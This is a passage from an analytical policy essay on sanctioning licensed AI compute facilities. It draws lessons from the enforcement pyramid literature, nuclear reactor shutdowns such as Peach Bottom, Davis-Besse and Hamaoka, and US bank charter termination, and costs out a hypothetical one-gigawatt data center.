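# Revoking, suspending and sanctioning licensed compute facilities

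## Licenses, sanctions and the cost of closing a compute facility

A license is a government's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear plant, a bank or a television station. The operator must meet the license conditions for as long as it holds the license. These might include a security standard or a rule about reporting accidents. If the operator breaks a condition, the authority can suspend the license until the operator meets stated terms, or revoke it permanently. Less severe options are to fine the operator, limit part of its business, or agree to a settlement under which an outside monitor checks its work.

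A compute facility is a data center, or a linked group of data centers, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Licensing these facilities would give a government some control over who builds those models and how carefully. How much control depends on what the government can do after a breach. The most obvious penalty, closing the facility, is hard to use because it idles tens of billions of dollars of equipment and cuts off customers who did nothing wrong.

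### Two proposals for large computing sites

No country appears to license compute facilities as such, though this is hard to prove. Data centers need ordinary permits, such as those for generator exhaust, but these permits do not depend on what the computers are doing.

In the United States, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill introduced in Congress that December, would have required large computing sites to register but not to obtain a license. It covered machines in one place, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training advanced models. Owners would have had to report each site's location and ownership to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office's main power would have been to review models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and prohibit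 their release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and a data center owner who failed to report would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for "appropriate relief", a term that might have been read broadly, but the bill had no clause on closing a site.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from an advocacy group that wants superintelligent AI prohibited, proposes a "compute license" for cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 operations per second. To keep the license, they would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The threshold is a thousand times lower than the one in the 2024 bill, so it would cover far smaller sites. Training a large model and building applications on one would require separate licenses. An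 expert board could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications, but the brief sets out no fines, suspension or revocation for a data center that breaks its license terms.

One proposal includes only sanctions and the other only a license, so anyone designing a system with both has to borrow from how older industries are regulated.

### The enforcement pyramid

Most writing about how regulators should escalate starts from the enforcement pyramid. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of corporate crime, first argued for it in a book on coal mine safety, but people now cite the version in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each layer of the pyramid is a type of response, and its size represents that response's share of all enforcement. In the chapter's example, the regulator starts at the wide base by trying to persuade the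 operator to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil monetary penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction), then brings a criminal prosecution, then shuts down the plant or suspends its license. Revocation is at the tip. Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than about these particular steps, which they thought would not suit banking.

They had two arguments for beginning with talk, which rest on opposite views of business. The first, which doesn't assume that the firm is decent, draws on John Scholz's model of regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both do worse when both cheat than when neither does. If the same players meet repeatedly, a player often does well with a strategy called tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats,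 and forgiving as soon as it stops.

Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes also led to the same advice. He met managers who did costly things without any legal threat, because it was the law or because they agreed with the inspector. Such managers lose the will to police themselves when inspectors treat them as crooks. Persuasion also takes less time than punishment (a punitive mine inspectorate can spend more time in court than in mines), and inspectors who use it hear more than those who act like police. Braithwaite watched safety directors take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to correct, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed.

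Persuasion alone fails because some firms, some of the time, care only about money. Even a firm that intends to comply eventually can gain by haggling, since every month of talks postpones the expense. Delay stops being worthwhile only if it reliably leads to a heavier sanction. A few operators respond to neither appeals nor fines. Some of Braithwaite's informants told him about nursing home owners who let the state put them out of business rather than take instruction. For such operators, the regulator needs a sanction that removes their ability to do harm, such as revoking their license.

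Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only power is to revoke licenses has nothing to threaten an ordinary offender with. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that only an extraordinary offense could justify it. Very harsh law can therefore produce very little regulation, much as juries acquit when they think the fixed sentence excessive. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated this with five offenses of rising seriousness and only two penalties, which fit the third and fourth. The two mildest offenses go unpunished because both penalties look too severe for them, and the worst may even be profitable because neither penalty is severe enough.

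They also expected that the taller the pyramid, the less often a regulator would need to use the sanctions at its tip. Their evidence was a classification of 96 Australian agencies by enforcement habits. One cluster, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers and almost never used them. The central bank, for example, could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. This evidence is only suggestive, since Braithwaite conceded in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. The cluster also includes the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose main power was to revoke licenses, even though they had used revoking a television license as an example of a threat too drastic to be believed. A low count of enforcement actions doesn't show whether an agency is being quietly obeyed or has given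 up enforcing.

### Tests, critics and Braithwaite's revisions

The pyramid is part of a wider theory called responsive regulation, which researchers had rarely tested as a whole before *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009). Nielsen and Parker measured how businesses perceived a regulator's moves and countermoves during an investigation. They used data from a survey in which 999 large Australian businesses answered a mailed questionnaire in 2004 and 2005 about the country's competition and consumer regulator. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) describes the survey more fully.

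The 2009 paper found little evidence that tit-for-tat took place. Where it did, a little evidence suggested that it changed firms' behavior but not their attitudes. The paper found clearer effects on attitudes, and none on behavior, for a gentler reading of the theory that draws on restorative justice and its stress on dialogue and repair. The 2011 paper sorted firms by their opinion of the regulator. Firms that saw it as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair did better on management and attitudes, but they were a minority. A firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

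The evidence comes from a single survey on competition law, in which firms reported on themselves. Well-run companies may think better of their regulator, in which case their good compliance would explain their opinion rather than result from it. The most important finding for a licensing authority is probably that the regulator seldom moved up the pyramid to harsher sanctions.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) helps to explain why. It draws on fifty interviews in 2005 with staff of the British environment and food department, across seven areas that included fisheries, pesticides and illegal dumping. The interviews illustrate the difficulties of enforcement but do not test the pyramid against an alternative. Agencies lack the money, political backing or proof to take the next step. In fisheries, an audit report cited in the paper found that inspectors would send some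 written warnings only when the evidence would have stood up in court, so those warnings needed as much proof as a prosecution. Where several agencies regulate one operator, the operator cannot tell which agency's signals to follow. Returning to milder measures is also hard, because a harsh sanction damages the relationship on which persuasion depends.

Two of their objections apply directly to compute facilities. First, when a breach could lead to catastrophe, starting with a polite letter and escalating slowly may be the wrong response, and the regulator may need its most severe sanctions at once. Second, some sanctions are too drastic to use, and their example is revoking a major utility's license. A very large data center that many others depend on resembles a utility. If both objections hold, regulators will have to rely mostly on measures in the middle of the pyramid that are strong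 enough to stop the danger quickly and limited enough that an official will be willing to order them.

Baldwin and Black also relay the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that responsive regulation is unfair because the regulator reacts to how cooperative the offender is, and only loosely to how much harm the offense did. A cooperative operator that left AI models open to theft might get a letter, while an uncooperative one that filed paperwork late might be fined. Published guidelines can narrow that gap, but they remove some of the flexibility that made the pyramid attractive.

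The enforcement pyramid has remained popular despite these problems. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) observes that gradual escalation has proved hard to put into practice in many respects. He suggests that officials liked the theory anyway because it endorsed their professional discretion, and that scholars liked having a practical tool that fitted the prevailing wish to keep politics out of economic regulation. If he is right, the pyramid's wide adoption is weak evidence that it works.

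Braithwaite has moved some way toward his critics. In his later version, as Baldwin and Black report it, the regulator still starts with negotiation but then decides what to do next based on its judgment of the firm. It continues talking with well-meaning firms, uses deterrence on calculating ones, and stops incompetent or irrational ones from operating, for example by revoking their licenses. Braithwaite also argues that campaign groups and other businesses can add pressure where the state is weak. His website cites studies from 2016, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, as evidence that responsive regulation works. The revised approach addresses the criticism that tit-for-tat wastes effort on firms that will never respond. But the regulator must judge a firm's character before choosing its next step, which is hardest when the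 firm has hidden something.

### Notice and a chance to comply

Federal agencies in the United States have limited freedom to start high on the enforcement pyramid. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license must normally give the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" before it opens proceedings. The clause does not list fines among the actions that require these steps.

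The rule lets an agency skip both steps in cases of willfulness, or where public health, interest or safety requires it. Individual agencies fill in the details. *Opportunity for compliance*, the version that ATF, the federal firearms and explosives bureau, applies to explosives licenses, gives the holder 15 days from receipt of the notice to respond. An official who wants to rely on an exception has to allege it in the notice.

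For example, suppose a compute facility's license requires a second person to approve any copying of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) out of the secure part of the site. That control was missing for five months, and the operator did not report it. No theft has come to light, and whether managers knew about the gap is in dispute.

If managers did not know, the notice-and-cure rule heavily favors the operator, which can restore the control within days, demonstrate compliance, and argue that the ground for revocation no longer exists. Only the five months of past exposure cannot be cured. If managers knew and kept quiet, the agency can plead willfulness and go straight to proceedings. The main dispute is then over who knew what, and the operator holds most of the records. The safety exception avoids that dispute, and it fits best while the control is still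 missing. Once the operator has restored the control, an official has to explain why safety still requires acting before a notice and a reply. Some AI bills would add separate emergency powers.

### The example facility

We can put prices on the sanctions by imagining that this operator runs a site with one gigawatt of power for its servers. Some real sites are roughly this size or close to it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI infrastructure through satellite images and permits, expected five American sites to reach about a gigawatt of total power during 2026 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025), and Quartz (2026) noted that each had a different operator. A licensing authority would therefore have only a handful of very large licensees. That suits tit-for-tat, which needs repeated dealings, but closing one site would remove a noticeable share of the national supply of compute.

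| Feature | Example facility | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power for servers | 1 gigawatt | Assumed |
| Cost to build | $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware | Epoch AI, November 2025 |
| Useful life of the chips | 5 years | Assumed, inside the range of 3 to 7 years that Epoch AI tries |
| Yearly cost of owning and running it | $8.5 billion | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | Assumed |
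| Debt | $22 billion | Assumed, half the cost to build |
| Customers | One AI developer with 70% of capacity, and 200 smaller firms | Assumed |

Estimates of the building cost range from roughly $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report, cites about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer Foxconn's estimate for Nvidia's newer systems. Some of the variation comes from what people count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate falls from $44 billion to closer to $30 billion when the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads.

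The assumed entries are round numbers, and a real site could differ widely from them. Revenue of $10 billion leaves a modest margin over yearly cost. Heavy borrowing is plausible because the builders are running short of their own cash. According to a June 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

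The cost of an idle day follows from the yearly cost. Dividing $8.5 billion by 365 gives $23.3 million. An idle site saves its electricity, so that part has to come off. Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum on average, that the site needs 1.14 units of power for every unit the servers use, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 24 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $1.6 million a day

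That leaves about $22 million a day. Nearly all of it is the cost of buildings and chips, and the chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If they last five years, a month of closure uses up a sixtieth of that life. On Epoch AI's figures, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, or $36 million and $19 million a day before subtracting the saving on power. Foxconn puts the yearly power bill at $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation at about six times that, so depreciation alone comes to about $21 million a day, close to the $22 million estimate.

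In the operator's accounts, an idle day costs about $26 million, which is $27 million in lost revenue less the saved power. The two totals measure the same closure in different ways, so adding them would count most of the loss twice. Interest on the debt should not be added either, because Epoch AI's model already includes the cost of capital. Neither total includes what the 201 customers lose when their own services stop.

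A 30-day suspension therefore wastes about $650 million of capacity. If the 2024 bill's maximum fine of $1 million a day had applied to all of the roughly 150 days when the control was missing, the operator would have owed about $150 million, roughly the cost of shutting the site down for a week.

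## Nuclear reactors: long shutdowns without revocation

Thirty days is a short closure for a nuclear power plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has kept plants closed for about two years over misconduct and then let the same owners restart them. It may never have revoked the license of an operating power reactor, but this is hard to prove. It did not revoke the license at Peach Bottom or Davis-Besse, even though each case brought what was then the largest fine in the NRC's history.

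It is less clear how often the NRC revokes smaller licenses, such as those that let hospitals and factories keep radioactive materials. Shutting down one of these licensees harms the public far less than shutting down a reactor, so the reactor cases are a poor guide to how the NRC treats them.

### From a notice to a shutdown

The NRC's enforcement policy gives its staff discretion over which sanction to use. The mildest formal step is a notice of violation, a written finding that the licensee broke a requirement. Civil penalties are more severe, followed by orders that modify, suspend or revoke a license. The agency can also demand information at any stage.

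Two other instruments rest on the licensee's consent. A confirmatory order makes the licensee's existing promises binding. According to the NRC's list of *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, the agency issued one to the Palisades plant in May 2016 to formalize commitments that came out of mediation. A confirmatory action letter is milder because it only records an agreement, but one still kept the Davis-Besse reactor closed for two years.

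### Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, an NRC regional office received a report that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, had been sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. The NRC initially found that control room staff, mostly on the night shift, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties over at least five months. A later staff paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had played video games and had sometimes left the control room area unattended.

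The example facility also ran for five months without its second-person check on copying model weights. The NRC closed the plant first and asked Philadelphia Electric for a plan afterwards, saying it no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The safety exception in section 558(c) leaves room for this kind of action. The NRC (1988) put part of the blame on plant and corporate managers, who had failed to identify and correct the problem. That helps to explain why the closure lasted so long, because showing that a company's managers have changed takes much longer than stopping operators from sleeping on the job.

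Milder sanctions had already failed. The NRC had issued eight notices of violation against the plant between 1970 and 1987, and the utility had paid $485,000 in penalties, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1989 report by Congress's auditors at GAO. An NRC chronology includes a $200,000 fine in June 1986, after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence. Another fine came seven weeks before the shutdown, for dismissing an employee who had engaged in legally protected activities.

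To reopen, the company had to submit a detailed plan for the NRC's approval. It reshuffled its management and worked through a maintenance backlog that was larger than it had thought. A Los Angeles Times news brief, *The Nation* (1989), also mentions a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs. The NRC and the utility held nine meetings for public comment. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. The chairman told the company, "We will be watching you very closely," as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The plant still had to complete a technical checklist before it could reach full power.

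While the plant was closed, the NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The NRC had never before fined individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown cost the company far more than the fine. Three Mile Island Alert, an advocacy group, records that in February 1988 the state utility commission cut the company's rates by $37 million a year until the plant restarted. Over the 14 months to the NRC's vote, the company lost about $43 million from this cut, roughly 35 times the fine, not counting the cost of replacing the plant's electricity.

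In a report subtitled *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, GAO judged that the NRC had handled the restart sensibly but had no written rules for what the agency or the utility should do after a shutdown. Without such rules, an operator cannot tell how long its plant will stay closed or which repairs to pay for first, and the regulator can be accused of making up the terms as it goes along.

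### Davis-Besse and the restart panel

By 2002 the NRC had a written procedure, Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, for reactors shut down with performance problems. It used the procedure at Davis-Besse in Ohio. According to Nuclear Engineering International, maintenance workers there found on March 5, 2002, that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor vessel head, the lid of the steel vessel that holds the fuel. The corrosion had not yet caused an accident.

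On March 13 the NRC sent the owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, a confirmatory action letter. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (2004), the letter recorded the company's agreement not to restart without NRC approval and listed work to complete first. The NRC therefore did not need a shutdown order. The company had little to gain by refusing, since it could not realistically run the reactor with a hole in its lid.

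At the end of April the NRC set up a restart oversight panel. The panel's charter names eight members, including regional managers, headquarters staff, a risk analyst and the senior inspector stationed at the plant. The company wrote a plan for returning to service, the NRC wrote a restart checklist, and the panel coordinated the inspections that determined whether each item was finished.

The panel tracked the work in a table, NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), whose final version ran to 47 pages. Each row gave an issue, its source, the person responsible and the document that closed it. One row, opened in February 2003, concerned the company's answer to an NRC letter about debris clogging a sump. Someone had found the answer "incomplete and inaccurate", and the panel did not close the item until January 2004. Written criteria had made the process easier to follow, but the company could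 not have worked out from the first list of tasks how long the shutdown would last, because this row was added almost a year into it.

The panel could recommend a restart but could not approve one. On February 26, 2004, its chairman, Grobe, recommended the restart to the regional administrator and the head of the NRC's reactor office. In his memorandum, *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), he also asked for a confirmatory order to bind the company after the plant reopened. The NRC approved the restart on March 8, almost exactly two years after its 2002 letter. It planned to have inspectors observe around the clock while the reactor started up and climbed to full power, and to carry out special inspections during the next operating cycle.

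The agency did not propose a fine until April 2005, when the plant had been running again for a year. ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator* reports that $5 million of the $5.45 million was for restarting and operating the plant in May 2000 without fully investigating and stopping a leak from the vessel head. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the company paid another $28 million under a settlement. Neither payment could have influenced the repairs, because the plant had already restarted.

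### What the law allows after revocation

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 law under which the NRC licenses reactors, provides for revocation. Section 188 (42 USC 2238) deals with a plant that the public still needs after its owner has lost the license. The Commission must first find that "the public convenience and necessity", or its own production program, requires the plant to keep operating. After consulting the state or federal agency with jurisdiction, it may order that someone take possession of the plant and run it. This can last as long as the Commission thinks necessary, or until a new license takes effect. The owner receives just compensation for the use of the facility.

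It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used section 188. But the power applies only after a revocation, so if the NRC has never revoked a power reactor's license, it cannot have used section 188 on one.

A similar clause for compute facilities would remove the objection that revocation cuts off innocent customers, but it would raise two problems. First, Section 188 does not specify who would run the plant, and at a large data center the only people who know the systems may be the employees whose conduct led to the revocation. Second, the government would have to pay the company it had just punished. The example facility costs $8.5 billion a year, so fair payment for a year's use could well be several billion dollars.

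### Hamaoka's earthquake data

In 2026, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had to deal with Chubu Electric, an operator that had deceived it for years. Chubu's Hamaoka plant stands on a coast where experts expect a very large earthquake. The company shut down the reactors there in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. In 2014 and 2015 it applied for the safety reviews it needed to restart two of them.

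A central part of each review was an estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might have to withstand. Chubu told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by 2012 and that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers who raised it in 2019 and 2021.

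The regulator learned of the fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025, about a decade after it began reviewing the applications. A tip also exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. Both cases suggest that a licensing authority should protect and reward insiders who report breaches, because an operator that controls the data can fool expert reviewers for a long time. Chubu tried to hide the evidence after the regulator started interviewing its staff, in part by overwriting data.

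In early January 2026, the chair of Japan's nuclear regulator said the review of Chubu Electric's plant would have to start from scratch or might end in rejection, the Associated Press reported in *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). A week later, the regulator took the milder course of pausing the review, ordering the company to explain itself by March 31 and deciding to inspect on site, according to Kim in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*.

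Chubu withdrew the applications itself on September 25, after the lawyers' report. The regulator told Jiji Press that no company had done so over misconduct before (*Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*). The main formal order that followed came from the industry ministry in November. The ministry told Chubu to submit a plan for preventing a repeat, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*.

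The penalties for individuals were modest. When Chubu submitted its plan on November 26, it announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, including Satoru Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred. He had retired, so the company could only ask him to return half of six months' pay, as *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports.

Chubu booked extraordinary losses of 370 billion yen for the half-year, according to dpa-AFX's *Chubu Electric Power Turns To H1 Loss, But Revenue Rises* (2026). These consisted of a 305 billion yen write-down of assets and a 65 billion yen loss on the value of nuclear fuel, so none of the total was fines. Chubu had also expected a restart to save it about 260 billion yen a year in bought-in power. Any new application must start from the beginning, and the two reactors are already 39 and 33 years old.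 Japan now lets owners add the time spent on safety reviews to a reactor's 60-year limit, but Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* explains that time lost through the owner's own fault cannot be added.

Hamaoka is weak evidence about revocation because its reactors were already shut down and the company was seeking approval to restart them. The regulator could therefore do the company great damage just by pausing its review. An authority that licenses compute facilities would have the same advantage over an operator that wanted to open or expand a site, but would lose much of it once the site was running.

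### Why revocation is rare

One possible explanation is that the industry has captured its regulator, so that officials protect the companies they are supposed to police. Critics of the NRC have some evidence for this. A 1987 congressional report said the agency had "abdicated its role as a regulator altogether" in some critical areas, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted by the blog A Medley of Potpourri. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the agency, complains of uneven treatment in its *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019). The NRC kept the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska closed until its owner had corrected known safety problems, yet it let two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California keep running. The agency also issues notices of enforcement discretion, in which it temporarily declines to enforce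 a license requirement. Its public list shows four for 2022 and two for 2023.

When security guards at Peach Bottom were later caught napping, the agency imposed no fine and did not shut the plant down, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. But the article notes that the 1987 case differed because operators had slept on duty as a deliberate practice, which managers knowingly tolerated.

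Regulatory capture may well explain lenient treatment of smaller breaches, but it doesn't explain well why even the most serious breaches didn't lead to revocation. In the same year as that congressional report, the NRC closed Peach Bottom within a week of a tip and kept it closed for two years. A captured agency would presumably have avoided such a long shutdown as well as revocation.

The need for electricity also does not explain much about why regulators shut reactors down without revoking their licenses. In March 1979 the NRC shut down five East Coast plants at once, taking about 4 gigawatts offline, because of an error in the software used to design their pipe supports. Devanney's *without regard to economic and social* cites this as an example of regulators ignoring the cost of their decisions. Japan's 54 reactors had supplied about 30% of its electricity, and within 14 months of the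 Fukushima accident none was running. *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) records that TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, did not restart any reactor until January 2026, when it brought back one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after nearly 14 years. Governments that can do without reactors for that long could also do without them after a revocation. The need for power is at most a reason to keep the option of restarting them.

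A better reason is that somebody has to look after a closed reactor. Its fuel remains dangerous, and the owner has to maintain the plant and eventually dismantle it. Even an owner that closes a plant for good therefore keeps a license. Atomic Insights' *It's too easy to permanently close a nuclear power plant*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, explains that the owner certifies that it has stopped operating the reactor and removed the fuel from it, and the NRC then amends the operating license to a "possession-only license". Full revocation would leave dangerous material with a company that no longer had permission to hold it. It is more doubtful that regulators are also lenient with owners to keep them solvent, since Pennsylvania cut Philadelphia Electric's income while its plant stood idle.

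A closed compute facility may still hold model weights that thieves would want to copy, much as a closed reactor may still hold radioactive waste. A possession-only license could require the operator to keep guarding the weights while withdrawing permission to train or run models with them.

The best explanation for the American cases is that a shutdown, like revocation, stops the danger and costs the owner far more than a fine. A shutdown also leaves the owner with a reason to pay for repairs, which revocation would take away. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy replaced the reactor head and many of its staff because it wanted to restart the plant. When petitioners asked for tougher action, the NRC (2004) answered that further enforcement would not increase its oversight, which was already at the highest level. The agency had an interest in defending its own choices, but it is hard to see what revocation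 would have added.

Much of this depends on how slowly reactors age. A two-year shutdown takes up about 3% of a reactor's 60-year life. The example facility's chips last only five years, so two idle years would use up 40% of their life. At $22 million a day, the shutdown would waste about $16 billion, more than half of what the computing hardware cost. The owner might abandon the site rather than work through a 47-page list.

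A compute authority that borrowed the restart panel would therefore have to make it much faster. It could let the site reopen once inspectors had confirmed that the missing control works, and leave the slower judgment about its managers until later, with inspectors on site around the clock as at Davis-Besse. That would be reasonable for a gap in controls on copying that the operator can close in days, but much harder to defend if the managers had hidden the gap, because the inspectors would be relying on records kept by the people they were checking.

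## Banks: charter termination and the Wells Fargo growth cap

The NRC could close Peach Bottom for two years because the plant would still be usable afterwards. A bank probably couldn't survive a closure that long, since its depositors would move their money and might never bring it back. US regulators can shut down a bank for misconduct but rarely do. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a milder sanction on Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank. It let the bank stay open but barred it from growing, and the limit lasted more than seven years.

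### Charters and deposit insurance

US banks need a charter, a license to operate issued by a state or, for national banks, by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). All national banks and most state banks must also carry deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors up to a limit if the bank fails. Because of this requirement, ending a bank's insurance will probably lead the chartering authority to close it, according to the FDIC's *Termination of Federal Deposit Insurance* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual.

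The power to end a national bank's charter dates from 1864. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* (12 U.S.C. 93), a bank forfeits its charter if its directors knowingly break national banking law or let their staff break it. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, must first prove the violation in federal court. Directors who took part are personally liable for the resulting losses.

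Congress added a money-laundering provision, section 93(d), in 1992 after the collapse of BCCI, a foreign bank with US operations that had allegedly served a drug cartel and two dictators. If a court convicts a national bank under either of two money-laundering statutes, the Comptroller must give notice that he intends to terminate its charter and must schedule a hearing. For certain reporting offenses, such as splitting up transactions to avoid reports, the Comptroller may do this but does not have to. A parallel provision, 12 U.S.C. 1818(w), puts state-chartered banks' deposit insurance at risk rather than their charters.

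Even the mandatory version requires only a hearing. The Comptroller then has to consider five factors:

- how far directors or senior executives knew of the offense or took part in it
- how far the bank already had policies designed to prevent it
- how fully the bank cooperated with investigators
- what controls it has added since
- how far closure would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit

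The first four would need little rewriting for a compute license. The last one tends to protect large operators because more people depend on them.

The FDIC also has a broader power, under section 1818(a)(2), to end a bank's insurance for unsafe or unsound practices, an unsafe condition, or a violation of a law or order. It must first give the bank's main regulator 30 days' written notice, so the regulator can try to get the problems fixed. If that fails, the FDIC notifies the bank and sets a hearing. Insurance continues for six months to two years after a termination order, and the bank must tell its depositors. Regulators of compute facilities could similarly delay the effect of a license revocation until customers have had time to leave.

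### How often banks lose their insurance or charters

None of the 375 enforcement actions the FDIC began from 2022 to 2024 was an involuntary termination of insurance, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The total includes 44 voluntary terminations, 39 of them at banks that no longer had deposits. It excludes closures for insolvency, in which the FDIC takes over a failed bank as receiver. American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*, an October 2024 article, found no use of the 1992 charter-termination provision. It is less clear how often courts have used the 1864 forfeiture power.

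The FDIC threatened to terminate banks' insurance much more often in the 1970s. Barnett (1976), then the FDIC's chairman, reported 19 actions to terminate insurance since January 1971 in *Statement on S. 2304, 94th Congress*. At least ten ended because the bank had substantially complied, after between seven months and just over two years. One bank merged with another, and two closed. Staff had recommended other terminations but withdrew those recommendations when the banks improved.

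These banks were small, none with more than $19 million in deposits, so closing one would have mattered little outside its own area. That probably made the threat easier to believe. Even so, Barnett's predecessor, Frank Wille, told Congress in 1975 that ending insurance was too severe for all but extreme cases. The usual alternative was a cease-and-desist order, which formally tells a bank to stop a practice, but it did not always deter banks. Wille asked for fines that would grow each day. His problem resembled Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a regulator with so few penalties that many offenses have no fitting punishment.

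The FDIC manual dates the decline in terminations to a 1991 law and "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to step in as a bank's capital falls. The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver or conservator. Termination may be rare partly because regulators now have faster ways to deal with a weak bank. This explanation hardly applies to profitable banks that break the law.

### How plea deals avoid a hearing

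Prosecutors have a large say in whether a profitable bank faces a hearing. Rohit Chopra, who sat on the FDIC's board as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), complained that prosecutors had designed plea deals to avoid the 1992 provisions. According to *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, a bank might plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, which is a separate offense from laundering and is not on the list. Or the conviction might fall on the bank's holding company, which the provisions do not cover.

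Davis Polk's *Dan Stipano discusses risk of bank charter revocation in money laundering cases* quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying of revocation that "it never really comes to this". He suggested that the Justice Department settles for lighter charges, or for an agreement to defer prosecution, to avoid disturbing the financial system. American Banker adds that a bank can plead guilty to obstructing an examination without raising the question of its charter.

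Chopra's draft *FDIC Enforcement Policy* would have closed much of this gap. The FDIC would begin termination proceedings against any insured bank convicted of an offense related to money laundering, using its broader power if the offense was not on the list. Chopra noted that proceedings could also end in a lesser restriction, such as a ban on offering new insured accounts. He thought it important that the law did not list a bank's size or clout among the factors. But a prosecutor who wants to protect a large bank can prevent the hearing by bringing a different charge.

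A law that made revocation hearings automatic for compute facilities could have the same weakness. If the trigger were a conviction for a named offense, prosecutors could avoid it in a plea deal. A safer law would base the trigger on facts the licensing authority finds itself, such as a missing security control, and would cover parent companies.

### The 2018 order against Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's misconduct became a national scandal in September 2016. The OCC, the CFPB and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined the bank $185 million after finding that it had opened roughly 1.5 million unauthorized accounts between 2011 and 2015, according to WBK's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2016) found unsafe or unsound practices in both the bank's sales and its management of sales risks. A consent order is a binding settlement in which a firm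 accepts duties to keep operating.

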